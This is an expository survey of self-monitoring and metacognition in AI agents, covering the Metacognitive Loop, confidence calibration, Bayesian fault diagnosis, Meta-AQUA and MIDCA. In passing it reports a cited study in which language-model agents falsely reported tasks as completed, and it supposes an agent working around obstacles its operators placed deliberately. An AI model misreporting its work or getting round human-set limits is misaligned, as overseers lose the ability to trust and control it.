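# Separate metacognitive components and learned self-monitoring in AI agents

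## Self-monitoring in an agent, and the ways to build it

An artificial agent that monitors itself tracks its own work as it goes, so that it can stop, retry or ask for help when the work goes badly. Psychologists call the same capacity in people metacognition. In March 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held its first Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert. No entrant got much beyond mile 7 of the 142-mile course. According to Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, one vehicle kept pushing against a fence that it could not see. It seems to have lacked the self-monitoring it needed to notice that it was stuck.

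Anderson and Perlis (2005) do not name the vehicle, but it was probably Caltech's. Nagle (2004), in *2004 Grand Challenge postmortem*, quotes DARPA's note that Caltech's entry veered off course at mile 1.3 and went through a fence, then tried to return to the road and could not get through the fence again. Officials shut it down by command. Scientific American's *Robots Come Up Short in the Grand Challenge* describes the vehicle as "confused by the accident", which implies more awareness than it had.

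Anderson and Perlis argue that if the vehicle had compared its actual progress with an expectation of forward progress, the mismatch would have been a first step towards getting out. This check requires no knowledge of fences, so it would have been just as useful to Sandstorm, Carnegie Mellon's entry, which ended the same race with its underside resting on a gravel berm and its wheels spinning. Once an agent detects that something is wrong, even if it doesn't know the cause, it can ask for help, proceed by trial and error, or give up and do something else.

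This kind of mismatch between prediction and observation is called an expectation violation, or anomaly. Anderson and Perlis thought that brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail when conditions differ from those its designers anticipated, was arguably the most important problem in AI. Another of their examples is a satellite that received a command to turn away from Earth but none to turn back. After it turned, no signal could reach it. A general expectation of frequent contact with Earth might have been enough to make it turn back.

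### Two levels, and the world beneath them

The vocabulary for self-monitoring comes from the psychology of memory. Nelson and Narens (1990), in *Metamemory*, divided cognitive processes into an object level and a meta-level, which contains a model of the object level. At the object level, a person memorises a list of words or searches for a name, and an artificial agent perceives, plans and answers. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object level to the meta-level, which keeps the model up to date. Metacognitive control is the flow in the other direction, by which the meta-level starts, continues or ends something at the object level. Nelson and Narens compare this to a telephone handset, with monitoring as listening and control as speaking. Control gives the meta-level no information about the object level, so it has to be combined with monitoring.

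They call a mechanism that monitors without controlling "spylike", like a time traveller who may watch history but not affect it. A confidence score that an agent prints and then ignores is an example.

Even when both directions work, the monitoring can be wrong. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it, but then recalled 49% of the items. They used their sense of mastery to decide when to stop studying, but it was a poor guide to what they had learned. Nelson and Narens therefore treat introspective reports as readings from an imperfect instrument and examine them for distortions instead of trusting them, much as a specialist in optics might examine a telescope. An agent's reports about itself should be examined in the same way.

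An account of agents that act has to include the outside world, which an account of memory can leave in the background. Cox and Raja (2008), in *Metareasoning*, therefore add a ground level beneath the object level and the meta-level. Acting takes place at the ground level, reasoning at the object level and metareasoning at the meta-level. The meta-level monitors and controls reasoning in the same way that the agent perceives the world and selects actions that change it. The meta-level's most basic decision is whether to continue reasoning. A planner that refines its plan in small steps always has a current best plan available, so the meta-level has to weigh the likely gain from another round of planning against the time it would take.

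In the desert, the fence and the vehicle's position belonged to the ground level and the driving software to the object level. As far as the accounts show, there was nothing at the meta-level. The missing check would have detected a fact about the world, the lack of forward motion, but the software would have used it to recognize that its plan was not working. The border between ordinary feedback and metacognition is therefore blurred. Nolte, Pomarlan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *How Metacognitive Architectures Remember Their Own Thoughts*, a review of 36 systems, and adopt the working test that a system is metacognitive if it uses models of itself in its interaction with itself. A thermostat fails this test, but a forward-progress check passes if the agent treats the stall as evidence about its own plan as well as the terrain.

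Researchers have tried to build a meta-level into two kinds of agent. The older kind is based on a cognitive architecture, usually modeled on the human mind. A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of structures, such as a working memory, long-term memories and a cycle for choosing actions, that lets a program acquire, store and use knowledge. Laird, Lebiere and colleagues (2025) discuss three of the best known, ACT-R, Sigma and Soar, in *A Proposal to Extend the Common Model of Cognition with Metacognition*. Nolte and colleagues cite a count in which only about a third of cognitive architectures have any metacognition.

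The newer kind is the language-model agent, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as a language model plus a harness. The model is a neural network that learned from data to produce text. The harness is ordinary code around the model that assembles the prompts, calls the tools, keeps the records and runs the loop of reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done. A monitor can be built into either the model or the harness. The textbook cites a 2026 study by Shapira and colleagues in which agents reported tasks as completed while the state of the system showed otherwise, because nothing had checked the reports against that state.

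### Two questions in one phrase

The choice between a "bolt-on" and a "trained-in" monitor combines two questions. The first is about structure, and asks whether the monitor is a distinct part that an engineer could identify and remove. The second is about origin, and asks whether someone specified the monitor's behaviour or it emerged from training. The two questions are independent, so all four combinations of answers are possible.

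| | Designers specified the behaviour | The behaviour came from training |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor is a distinct part | A rule-based monitor that compares readings with declared expectations | A probe, that is, a small separately trained classifier that reads a model's internal activity |
| The monitoring happens inside the reasoner | An impasse mechanism that starts new reasoning when the agent cannot choose an action | A model's own stated confidence in its answer |

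*The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems*, by Schmill, Oates and colleagues, presents the Metacognitive Loop as a plug-in for many sorts of AI systems. The loop is a rule-based monitor of this kind. The host agent declares what it expects, and the loop checks for violations. The impasse mechanism comes from Soar and Sigma, which open a new workspace for reasoning whenever their knowledge is not enough to choose an action. Laird and colleagues contrast this with architectures that add special modules "on top", since reasoning in the new workspace uses the same memories and machinery as the original reasoning.

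A probe learns to predict some property from the activations in one layer of a neural network, which are the numbers the network computes on its way to an answer. For a monitor, the property might be whether the answer is wrong. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a sufficiently powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of reading what the model encodes, and that the model may never use the information a probe finds. The second caution matters less to an engineer than to someone who wants to know how the model works, because a harness can act on information that the model ignores.

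Stated confidence needs no extra machinery at all. The prompt asks for a number along with the answer, and the same weights produce both.

The distinction between designed and learned self-monitoring is less clear in actual systems. In the Metacognitive Loop, a designer may supply the expectations, or the loop may learn them. *Toward Artificial Metacognition* (Shakarian, 2026) describes consistency checks on a model's output. Some use requirements that people wrote, and others use rules that an algorithm extracted from training data, so a rule-based check is not always a designed one. The same overview describes a Sudoku system that combines learned error detection with designed correction. One neural network fills in the grid, a second network, trained on artificially generated mistakes, marks the entries that look wrong, and a conventional solver corrects them.

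The rule-based monitor and the probe are both explicit components because designers added each as an identifiable part to monitor the agent. In learned self-monitoring, a model judges itself with its own weights. This includes stated confidence but excludes the probe, even though the probe is also learned.

Structure matters because engineers can run an agent with and without a separate monitor to see what difference it makes (an ablation test), or replace the monitor and leave the rest alone. Origin matters because designers who specified a monitor's behaviour can say in advance what will trigger it. Engineers can remove a trained probe, but they cannot read its trigger conditions off its weights. An impasse mechanism has a written trigger, but removing it would mean rebuilding the agent. Stated confidence has neither advantage, but it doesn't require anyone to list failures beforehand,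 which is a large part of its appeal.

### Calibration and discrimination

An agent's confidence reports can be judged on calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of success, and on discrimination, the extent to which confidence separates successes from failures. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on each of ten tasks and succeeds on six. Its calibration is poor because its stated confidence is 30 percentage points above its success rate. It shows no discrimination because it reported the same confidence for every task, so its reports don't help identify the four failures.

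*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) sets out the usual definitions. Write C for confidence and Z for the outcome, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Confidence is perfectly calibrated if Pr(Z = 1 | C) = C. The expected calibration error is the average distance from that ideal, E[|Pr(Z = 1 | C) − C|], which in the example is 0.30. The Brier score instead averages the squared error over the N individual tasks:

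Brier score = (1/N) Σ (cⱼ − zⱼ)²

Each success contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each failure contributes (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. Six successes and four failures add up to 3.30, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.33, where zero is perfect.

The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random ranking gives 0.5, as does an agent that always reports the same confidence, if ties count as half.

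Small changes to the example show that an agent can do well on one measure and badly on another. If the agent reports 60% on every task, calibration is perfect and the Brier score improves to 0.24, but AUROC stays at 0.5. An operator learns how often the agent fails, but not which tasks it is more likely to fail. If the agent instead reports 90% on the six tasks it gets right and 80% on the four it gets wrong, the expected calibration error rises to 0.38, worse than at the start. But discrimination is perfect, and a rule that sends every task below 85% to a person would catch all four failures.

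The Murphy decomposition separates the two properties that the Brier score combines. The score equals a reliability term (the squared calibration gap), minus a resolution term (how much success rates differ between confidence levels), plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the agent that always reports 90%, the score is 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33.

*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) shows why the separation matters in practice. It compared a language model's stated confidence with a signal from its internal activity and a signal from behavioural consensus. The preregistered prediction that the three would differ in calibration failed, with calibration errors of 0.036, 0.037 and 0.043, too close to tell apart. But consensus had more than double the resolution of stated confidence, a difference that calibration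 alone would not have shown. The calibration comparison is rough, because the figures pool different sets of questions for the different signals.

An agent that reports 90% confidence in every answer is only a mild exaggeration. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a dataset of answers and stated confidence from 33 frontier models, cites earlier findings that stated confidence is often too high and clusters near the top of the scale. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) found that training can improve discrimination. For an agent that has to decide when to stop and ask, poor calibration is a lesser fault than poor discrimination, because an operator can adjust the threshold for asking, but no threshold helps if the agent is equally confident when right and when wrong. Calibration matters more when someone has to weigh the stakes, since a person deciding whether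 to accept a 5% chance of deleting the wrong database needs the 5% to be accurate.

A rule-based monitor that only raises alarms produces no confidence level to calibrate. It can be judged instead by its coverage, which is the share of the agent's actual failures it can detect, and by its false alarms.

### What makes an agent governable

An agent that monitors itself well is not thereby under anyone's control. Caltech's vehicle did not register its own failure, and officials could stop it all the same. An agent with excellent self-monitoring might, conversely, work its way around every obstacle, including one that a person had put there on purpose. An agent is governable to the extent that its operator, the person or organisation responsible for running it, can do four things:

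- inspect it, which means finding out what the monitor registered and why the agent then carried on or stopped;
- adjust it, by changing an expectation, a threshold or a response and knowing what else will change as a result;
- interrupt it in the middle of a task, whatever the agent's own estimate of how the task is going;
- hold it to limits, such as a spending cap or a ban on deleting files, which stay in force when the agent's reasoning points the other way.

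An agent can let an operator read its self-assessment without explaining it or making it easy to correct. For example, an agent may state a confidence of 90% without giving reasons, and an operator who thinks the figure is too high has to retrain the model or adjust the figure outside the model.

Self-monitoring was first meant to make machines more independent, not to help people oversee them. Anderson and Perlis wanted to increase machines' "agency and freedom of action" so that they could work where people cannot supervise them constantly, and they wanted a system to alter its own decision-making components where necessary. That aim is sensible for a vehicle alone in the desert, but the system may change after an operator has inspected it. The same detector can be used to alert a person or to start a repair by the agent itself. In the Caltech vehicle, a check for forward progress could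 have triggered a radio message to the crew or put the vehicle into reverse.

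## The case for a general monitor attached to the agent

A check for forward progress would have helped one vehicle with one kind of trouble. Anderson, Perlis and a changing group of colleagues around the University of Maryland spent more than a decade on the Metacognitive Loop, which they wanted to work with almost any agent and to handle troubles that nobody had listed for that agent. The approach rests on the view that an agent needs far less knowledge to recover from a surprise than to foresee it.

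### Why watch the agent and not the world

In *The metacognitive loop I*, Anderson, Oates and colleagues (2006) define a perturbation as any change, in the world or in the agent itself, that affects the agent's performance. Examples are a blocked road and a sensor that has drifted out of calibration. An agent is perturbation-tolerant if it quickly recovers its usual performance.

Schmill and colleagues use the term defensive design for anticipating likely problems and building in a solution to each, an approach they consider "often a losing battle". Every vehicle in the 2004 Grand Challenge had completed a mile-long obstacle course to qualify, but every one then met a situation its designers had not prepared it for. Perlis (2010), in *BICA AND BEYOND*, finds the same problem in formal logic. A rule that birds fly needs an exception for penguins, and that exception needs its own exception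 for a penguin with a propeller. Logicians can write down the exceptions they know about, but new ones keep turning up. Perlis also argues that machine learning did not solve the problem by itself, because most learning systems could not detect that something had gone wrong and that they now needed to learn.

Anderson and colleagues favor monitoring the agent's performance over trying to catch every relevant change in the world. They argue that the world is too large and detailed to model, and that nobody can know beforehand which parts of it will matter. The agent, by contrast, is "relatively small", and its designers know what good performance looks like. A performance monitor will detect any change in the world that affects performance, and there is little reason to use resources on detecting other changes. The agent still has to look at the world, but it can use the anomaly to decide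 where to look.

This is a good argument for a robot with a dozen sensors. It is less obviously right for an agent that reasons inside a large neural network, although an engineer can still monitor that agent's performance. Anderson and colleagues also concede that the monitor does not detect a new reward in a region the agent has learned to avoid, because the agent's performance stays the same.

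Detecting trouble is only useful if the agent can do something about it. The Maryland group's boldest claim is that a short list of responses is enough for nearly everything. *The Metacognitive Loop*, by Haidarian, Dinalankara and colleagues, lists examples such as giving up on the task, asking for help, trying again, ignoring the problem, making small random changes, confirming the data, checking the equipment, shutting down and starting training. People get through unfamiliar situations with much the same responses. Perlis imagines someone carried off to Finland in the middle of the night, who would be astonished and worried but would find a way to survive, ask for help and eventually get home.

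Haidarian and colleagues raise an objection to their own approach. An agent that needs sensible expectations and responses for every situation may need the same broad knowledge of the world that its designers were unable to supply. Perlis also concedes that one part of the Loop might turn out to be as hard as the whole problem of AI. They answer that the responses don't have to be clever. A stuck robot can avoid making things worse by stopping its wheels and calling for help, even if it doesn't understand its predicament. The group rightly treated the question of whether a small set of responses covers most failures as empirical.

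### Note, assess, guide

To attach the Loop to a host, an engineer has to give the Loop the host's expectations, access to its sensor readings, and a list of the corrective actions the host can perform. *Toward an Integrated Metacognitive Architecture* (Cox, Oates and Perlis, 2011) gives the example of a robot whose action "go to location X" comes with the expectation "be at location X within ten seconds". Expectations change with the activity, since a vehicle's sensors should give different readings when it is braking than when it is accelerating.

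The Loop then runs through three phases. In the *note* phase, it compares expectations with observations and flags any mismatch. In the *assess* phase, it estimates how serious the anomaly is and what probably caused it. In the *guide* phase, it selects a response, which the host carries out. The Loop keeps monitoring because each response comes with an expectation that it will work. If the trouble persists, the Loop marks the response as a failure and selects another.

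Early versions used formal logic to note anomalies. If the program expects A to happen and observes that it has not, the two statements contradict each other, and in classical logic every statement follows from a contradiction. Anderson and Perlis therefore used active logic, in which each inference takes a step of time and the program can flag a contradiction and set it aside before drawing further conclusions from it. In their example, a person waits in a restaurant for a friend who is due at noon. A few minutes later, the knowledge base contains both "I see her" (expected) and "I don't see her" (observed). The program flags the conflict, matches it to the type "missed appointment" and selects the first remedy stored under that type, which is to phone her. If an anomaly matches no stored type, the program falls back on asking for help, trial and error, postponing the task, giving up or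 ignoring the problem.

A monitor can also get stuck. Anderson and Perlis wanted the Loop to be simple and fast, with no deep reasoning. As a safeguard, if enough time passes without progress on a goal, the delay counts as an anomaly and forces a decision to drop the goal, postpone it or seek help.

### Three ontologies and a network

The group built its first loops separately for each host, with detailed rules about how that host worked. A general module needed a vocabulary that would suit any host. In *Ontologies for Reasoning about Failures in AI Systems*, Schmill, Josyula and colleagues argue that system failures, described abstractly enough, fall into a limited number of kinds, which they set out to catalogue.

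The catalogue consists of three ontologies, which are hierarchies of connected concepts. The indications ontology holds signs of trouble, such as "reward not received". The failures ontology holds possible causes, such as "sensor failure", which divides into a sensor that reports nothing and a sensor that reports wrong values. The responses ontology holds remedies, from general ones such as "modify predictive models" to specific actions a particular host can take. The monitor matches a violated expectation to a concrete indication, reasons through abstract causes, and arrives at a concrete action. Host designers fill in the concrete indications and actions, while the abstract concepts that connect them are supposed to stay the same for every host.

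Earlier versions linked signs directly to remedies. Schmill, Josyula and colleagues added the layer of causes because one sign can point to several causes, and some causes only become plausible when several signs occur together. A missing reward might mean that a sensor has failed or that the agent's model of its surroundings is out of date, and each problem needs a different remedy.

The engineering field of fault detection, isolation and recovery follows a similar sequence. According to Haidarian and colleagues, it differs in that its fixes tend to be specific to one system.

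By 2011 the Loop treated the ontologies as a Bayesian network, a graph in which the probability of each variable depends on the variables that point to it. Cox and colleagues describe every variable as true or false. An indication is true if the Loop has observed it. A failure is true if it has occurred, which nobody can observe directly, so the network computes its probability from the indications. A response is true if it would probably repair the failure. Each response has a cost, and the Loop chooses the one with the highest expected utility.

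### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the Loop by assuming that only one cause can be present at a time. A driverless vehicle expects to move forward but gets a reading of "no forward progress". Its designers have listed three possible explanations: an obstacle the vehicle cannot see, a faulty motion sensor, or a blip in the reading when nothing has failed. For each, they have estimated how common it is (the prior probability) and how likely it is to produce that reading. Multiplying these two estimates and dividing by the sum of all three products, 0.1168, gives the explanation's probability given the reading (the posterior probability).

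| Cause | Prior | Chance of "no forward progress" | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unseen obstacle | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.0900 | 0.77 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.0180 | 0.15 |
| No failure | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.0088 | 0.08 |

One bad reading has raised the probability of an obstacle from 10% to 77%. Suppose that a successful repair is worth 10 units. Backing up and steering around costs 1 and gets past an obstacle with probability 0.8, but does nothing for a sensor. Asking a person for help costs 6 and fixes either fault with probability 0.95. The expected utilities are:

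- backing up: 10 × (0.77 × 0.8) − 1 ≈ 5.2
- asking for help: 10 × (0.925 × 0.95) − 6 ≈ 2.8

The vehicle backs up. Schmill and colleagues describe an earlier version of the Loop that would have made the same choice by a different rule. It multiplied each response's cost by its probability of failure and preferred the response with the lowest result. Here that gives about 0.4 for backing up and 0.7 for asking for help. Oddly, this rule always puts a response that costs nothing first, however unlikely it is to work.

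Suppose the vehicle backs up, drives forward and again makes no progress. Backing up fails for one obstacle in five and never fixes a faulty sensor, so the second reading makes an obstacle less likely. If the two readings are independent given the cause, the posteriors become about 0.51 for the obstacle and 0.49 for the sensor. The utility of backing up again falls to 3.1 and that of asking for help rises to 3.5, so the vehicle asks for help. The real Loop would also lower its estimate of the chance that backing up works, which would widen the gap.

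Suppose the vehicle is stuck on a gravel berm, as Sandstorm was, and the designers didn't think to list this cause. The posteriors must add up to one, so the calculation still divides all the probability among the listed causes. The results are exactly the same as before, with 0.77 for an obstacle that isn't there, and an operator can't tell from them that every listed cause is wrong. The vehicle tries to back up, fails, and asks for help. The person who arrives sees the gravel and tows the vehicle off.

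The vehicle got out even though the diagnosis was wrong both times, because a helper with a tow rope does not need the diagnosis. The Maryland group expected general responses to make up for incomplete knowledge in this way. But the rescue depended on an expectation that happened to catch the trouble and on a person who could answer the call. The lost satellite was pointing away from Earth and could not ask anyone for help. The rescue also depended on the costs the designers assigned to each response. If they had set the cost of asking for help at 7 instead of 6, the vehicle would have spent another round trying to back up.

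A designer could add "something else" to the list. If it has a prior of 0.01, taken from "no failure", and the same 0.9 chance of producing the reading, its probability rises to 0.07 after the first reading and 0.20 after backing up fails. An operator would at least see growing doubt about the list. However, someone has to make up the 0.9 for a cause that nobody has described, and only general remedies, such as asking for help, make sense for it.

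Anderson, Schmill and colleagues acknowledged in *Toward Domain-Neutral Human-Level Metacognition* that the links between the ontologies were still very sparse. They had not settled how to set the weights on those links, or whether the same weights would work for different hosts. Schmill and colleagues also left open when to declare that a response has failed, since some repairs take time to work and others depend on chance.

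### The Boston train and the armoured pillbox

The group's main application was dialogue. TRAINS-96 was a simulation in which a user directed trains in ordinary English. Suppose there are two trains in Boston, and the user says, "Send the Boston train to New York." The program picks the wrong one, and the user objects, "No, send the Boston train to New York." The original program sends the same train again. According to Haidarian and colleagues, the version with the Loop detects that the user said no and then repeated the order. It identifies its choice of train as a possible mistake and sends a different one. If there is no other train in Boston, it asks the user to name the train.

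A later dialogue system, Alfred, had a wider range of expectations. One was that every word the user typed would be in its dictionary. When a user asked it to send "the Metro" to Boston, that expectation failed, and Alfred asked what the word meant. After learning that this was another name for the Metroliner, a train in its records, it carried out the order. Alfred also expected answers within a time limit, a simple check without which a program might wait forever. If a user stayed silent, Alfred repeated its question, then asked whether everything was OK, and finally stopped expecting a reply.

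The second demonstration used Bolo, a video game in which players drive tanks and capture small forts called pillboxes. Anderson, Schmill and colleagues gave their tank a plan with three steps: find the nearest pillbox, drive over it, and repeat until there are none left. The plan worked until the researchers added armoured pillboxes, which shoot and which a tank cannot drive over. With only the basic plan, the tank would drive up to an armoured pillbox, fail to capture it and keep trying until the pillbox destroyed it. The game would then issue a new tank, which would do the same.

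The Loop's main expectation was that the tank would survive. When the pillbox destroyed the tank, the Loop classified the loss as a probable error in the plan and started a procedure to revise the plan. The procedure compared sensor readings from failed and successful captures and identified the pillbox's armour level as the relevant difference. The tank had no record of an action that would lower the armour, so the procedure ranked the actions whose effect on armour was unknown and tested them until it found that firing worked. It added firing to the plan, and the next tank shot at armoured pillboxes until their armour was gone and then drove over them.

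The designers had not told the tank that firing would help, so in that sense it found a solution they had not built in. But they had given it a sensor for armour, the ability to fire, and an algorithm for finding and testing missing steps, so it only had to connect existing parts. At least one tank was lost in the process, which is a minor loss in a game but would be unacceptable for a rover on Mars.

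Schmill, Josyula and colleagues trace two problems through the ontologies, the loss of a tank and a contradiction in Alfred's record of what the user wants in a railway dialogue, and find that their paths converge. Both count as an "unanticipated state change", which points to an error in one of the host's models. In the dialogue case, the Loop first deletes the outdated intention. This removes the contradiction but not its source, and when the user repeats the order, a second contradiction leads the Loop to check the assumption that any Boston train would do. The shared path is weak evidence for a common core, because "model error" is so broad a category that both problems would be expected to fit it. Most of the useful work was specific to each problem, in the search for a missing action in the tank case and the handling of references in the dialogue case.

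The demonstrations also support the claim that an agent recovers better if it monitors its own expectations more strongly than they support the claim that a single monitor fits every host. Support for the second claim is weaker because, as Perlis acknowledges, the group built the capabilities for its early systems separately. Perlis and Cox (2012), in *Clashes in the Infosphere, General Intelligence, and Metacognition*, report that they later attached a prototype of the general module to search-and-rescue robots, Mars-style rovers, a simulated air traffic control system and a dialogue system. Even then, the connection was not quite "plug-and-play", the phrase Haidarian and colleagues use for it. To build the ontologies for dialogue, the team reviewed the research on human conversation and ran experiments in which people talked to chatbots.

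A general monitor may also be more than a simple host needs. Anderson and colleagues tested the Loop on small learning agents in a grid world and found that it helped most after large changes, and that drastic responses to very small changes could do harm. Schmill and colleagues admit that such an agent has so few ways to fail and so few remedies that a programmer could easily have anticipated them all and written them into the agent directly. The case for the Loop is therefore strongest for complicated hosts, but complete expectations are also hardest to write for them.

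### What the Loop's builders conceded

In a 2011 paper, Cox, Oates and Perlis assessed the Loop and Meta-AQUA, a story-understanding program that keeps a record of its own reasoning, and concluded that neither was a full metacognitive architecture. They also noted that two of the four applications they listed for the Loop, robot navigation and the learning agents, were not strictly metacognitive. In those systems the monitor acted directly on behaviour, with no explicit knowledge base and no beliefs to correct.

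The Loop has no model of memory or retrieval, so if a host fails because it retrieved the wrong fact, the Loop may detect the bad result but cannot trace the error to retrieval.

The Loop also has no explicit model of the host as a whole, so it can't be used to find out, for example, which kinds of task the host is good at. An operator could learn from it that the vehicle has stopped, but not that the vehicle tends to stop on gravel. This is an awkward admission, because the original argument was that the agent is small enough to model accurately. The Loop holds only a list of expectations that come from the host's designers or its own experience, and a list of things the host can do about them.

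Finally, the Loop has no measure of confidence during a task, so it cannot judge whether the host is getting close to an answer. Its network calculates probabilities only for the possible causes of a failure, and only after an expectation has been violated. If the host reasons its way to a wrong answer on time and with every reading in its normal range, the Loop will not detect the error.

Cox, Oates and Perlis called for a new architecture that would deal with metacognition from the start, rather than adding the missing parts to the Loop. By 2012, Perlis and Cox had begun to build one, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture (MIDCA). Perlis had spent years arguing for a monitor that engineers could attach to an existing agent, but now he wanted to design the agent and its monitor together.

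## The case for an agent that records and diagnoses its own reasoning

Cox, Oates and Perlis give the example of a man who greets a new acquaintance as Bill and learns that his name is John. The Metacognitive Loop could detect the mismatch and respond by trying again or asking for help, but they also want to know why the wrong name came up. In their explanation, the man had stored the name John under cues that did not fit the situation, so he did not recall it when he needed it. This explanation shows that the cues need repair.

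A second tradition of separate monitors relies on such explanations. Its builders hold that an agent has to know why its reasoning failed, because if it knows only that it failed, it may recover and then repeat the mistake. Cox, Oates and Perlis call this approach knowledge-rich and the Loop's Bayesian network knowledge-light. The extra knowledge consists of a reasoning trace, which is a stored record of the agent's reasoning steps, and a library of ways reasoning goes wrong.

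### Five phases from record to repair

Nolte and colleagues found that systems of this kind typically work in five phases. In the example of the forgotten name, they would run as follows:

1. Modelling: the system turns the monitoring data into a model of its own reasoning. A search of memory with certain cues returned "Bill".
2. Diagnosis: it looks for errors or poor performance in that model. The name was wrong.
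3. Pinpointing: it looks for the cause. The cues for "John" did not match the situation.
4. Choosing a strategy: it compares possible remedies and selects one, such as storing the name under better cues.
5. Repair: it works out the details and directs the object level to carry them out.

Some systems merge or skip phases. Most use much the same methods on their own reasoning as on problems in the outside world, so their engineers don't have to build everything twice.

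The Loop's three steps are similar to the phases from diagnosis onwards, but the Loop has little that corresponds to the first phase. Nolte and colleagues excluded one version of the Loop from their review because it recorded the host's actions in its environment but none of the host's internal events.

### A dog barks at a vase

The most fully documented system in this tradition is Meta-AQUA, which Cox and Ram (1999) describe step by step in *Introspective multistrategy learning*. It reads short stories and tries to explain why the characters act as they do. Another program generates the stories and supplies them as structured concepts, so Meta-AQUA doesn't have to parse English. In one story, a police officer brings a dog to the house where a musician named Elvis is staying. The dog sniffs a vase and barks at it, the officer finds marijuana inside, and Elvis is soon under arrest.

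Meta-AQUA has the general knowledge that dogs bark at living things that threaten them. It has a stored case of gun smuggling but no knowledge of police dogs. A vase is not alive, so the dog's barking at one is an anomaly, and the program looks for an explanation. It retrieves its only explanation for barking and hypothesises that the vase threatened the dog. It finds nothing to confirm this, so it suspends the question. Near the end of the story, the program reads that the dog barks if it detects marijuana, which contradicts the hypothesis.

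The program then stops reading and turns to its trace. For each explanation it generated or checked, the trace contains its analysis of the input, its goal, the strategy it chose and the result, along with the grounds for each choice. The first task is to classify the symptom by comparing the expected outcome with the actual one. Cox and Ram distinguish five kinds of failure:

| | The program had an expectation | The program had no expectation |
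|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Contradiction: the outcome differed from the expectation. Unexpected success: the program expected to fail but succeeded | Impasse: the program tried to form an expectation and could not. Surprise: it never tried, but should have |
| Nothing happened | False expectation: the expected event never came | No failure to learn from |

The dog story is a contradiction, but that alone does not identify the cause. The program's knowledge, goals, reasoning methods or input may be missing or wrong, or the program may have the right knowledge and fail to retrieve it.

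Forgetting is awkward to record because it is something that did not happen. Meta-AQUA handles it by keeping long-term background knowledge separate from foreground knowledge, which is whatever the program is currently using. A forgotten fact is in the background but not the foreground, while a fact the program never had is in neither. To repair the failure, the program has to acquire a missing fact, but only has to reorganise its memory to find a forgotten one.

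To find the cause, Meta-AQUA uses the symptom to look up a predefined explanation pattern, a small graph that connects a kind of failure to its likely causes. It matches the pattern against the trace and checks whether the pattern's conditions hold. If they do not, it tries the next pattern, and if no patterns are left, the diagnosis fails.

The pattern that fits the dog story describes a reasoner that applied an old explanation to a new situation and then found that explanation refuted. The pattern doesn't mention dogs, and Cox and Ram point out that it would apply equally to a story in which a girl hits a ball to a friend and the program, which has no other explanation for hitting, infers that she wants to hurt the ball. This is the best argument for a library of reasoning failures, because a designer can describe this kind of failure without ever having thought of police dogs.

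Applying the pattern to the trace reveals three faults. The program defined barking too narrowly, retrieved the threat explanation where it did not apply, and lacked the correct explanation. The pattern also comes with learning goals, which specify changes the program should make to its own knowledge. Here they are to reconcile the definition with what the dog did and to distinguish the two explanations for barking. The second goal requires a third, to turn the story's remark about one dog into a general explanation.

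Finally, a planner arranges the program's learning algorithms into a sequence that achieves these goals, much as it would plan the moves for stacking blocks:

1. Widen the definition of barking so that a dog can bark at any physical object.
2. Generalise the new explanation from this dog and this vase to dogs that detect contraband in containers.
3. Store the new explanation in memory.
4. Change the retrieval cues for both explanations, so that barking at a living thing brings up the threat and barking at a container brings up the contraband.

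When Meta-AQUA later reads about a police dog that barks at a refrigerator, it finds no anomaly and predicts contraband before the story mentions any.

The task in the example is easier than it would be outside the laboratory, because the story generator supplied the correct explanation and Meta-AQUA did not have to discover on its own that it was wrong. Cox and Ram left the last step of their algorithm, evaluating whether the learning had worked, for future research, although the simpler Loop already checked its repairs.

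### Repairs in the wrong order

Cox and Ram argue that the program needs a planner, rather than just running a suitable learning algorithm for each fault, because the algorithms interfere with one another. Suppose one algorithm deletes every memory whose confidence is at or below some threshold, and another raises the confidence of certain memories. If the deletion runs first, it destroys memories that the other algorithm would have strengthened. In the dog story, the retrieval cues depend on the definition of barking, so the program has to change the definition first. Otherwise, the new cues will be based on the outdated definition.

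In an ablation, Cox and Ram compared the full Meta-AQUA with a "reflexive" version that had no learning goals. Both versions had to understand stories from a generator that can produce a practically unlimited number of variations. The full version performed significantly better. When the learning algorithms ran in an arbitrary order, the program could perform worse than if it had learned nothing.

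The theory also appears in *Introspective Multistrategy Learning* (1996), a dissertation that Ram supervised. Nolte and colleagues cite tests that Cox published in 1996 and 1997, in which the complete Meta-AQUA consistently outperformed simpler versions.

Since the reflexive version could also learn, the comparison gives fairly direct evidence that deciding what to learn, and in what order, helped. It is weaker evidence for the trace and the diagnosis, because Cox and Ram did not remove them. The stories also came from a small world with few characters and problems, and the researchers had written the failure patterns for it. The finding about arbitrary order should worry anyone who runs a self-repairing agent, because an agent can correctly detect a failure, respond to it, and perform worse afterwards.

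### A cheap alarm and a costly diagnosis

Matching patterns to a trace takes time that the agent could spend on its task. MIDCA, the architecture that Cox and Perlis developed after the Loop, limits this time by dividing the work between two tracks. According to Nolte and colleagues, the "D-track" uses statistical models, including a neural network, to learn what observations normally look like and flag anomalies. MIDCA starts the "K-track", which reasons over traces in a similar way to Meta-AQUA, only when the D-track flags an anomaly. This division is sensible, but it means that the K-track can't diagnose faulty reasoning if the resulting observations look statistically normal.

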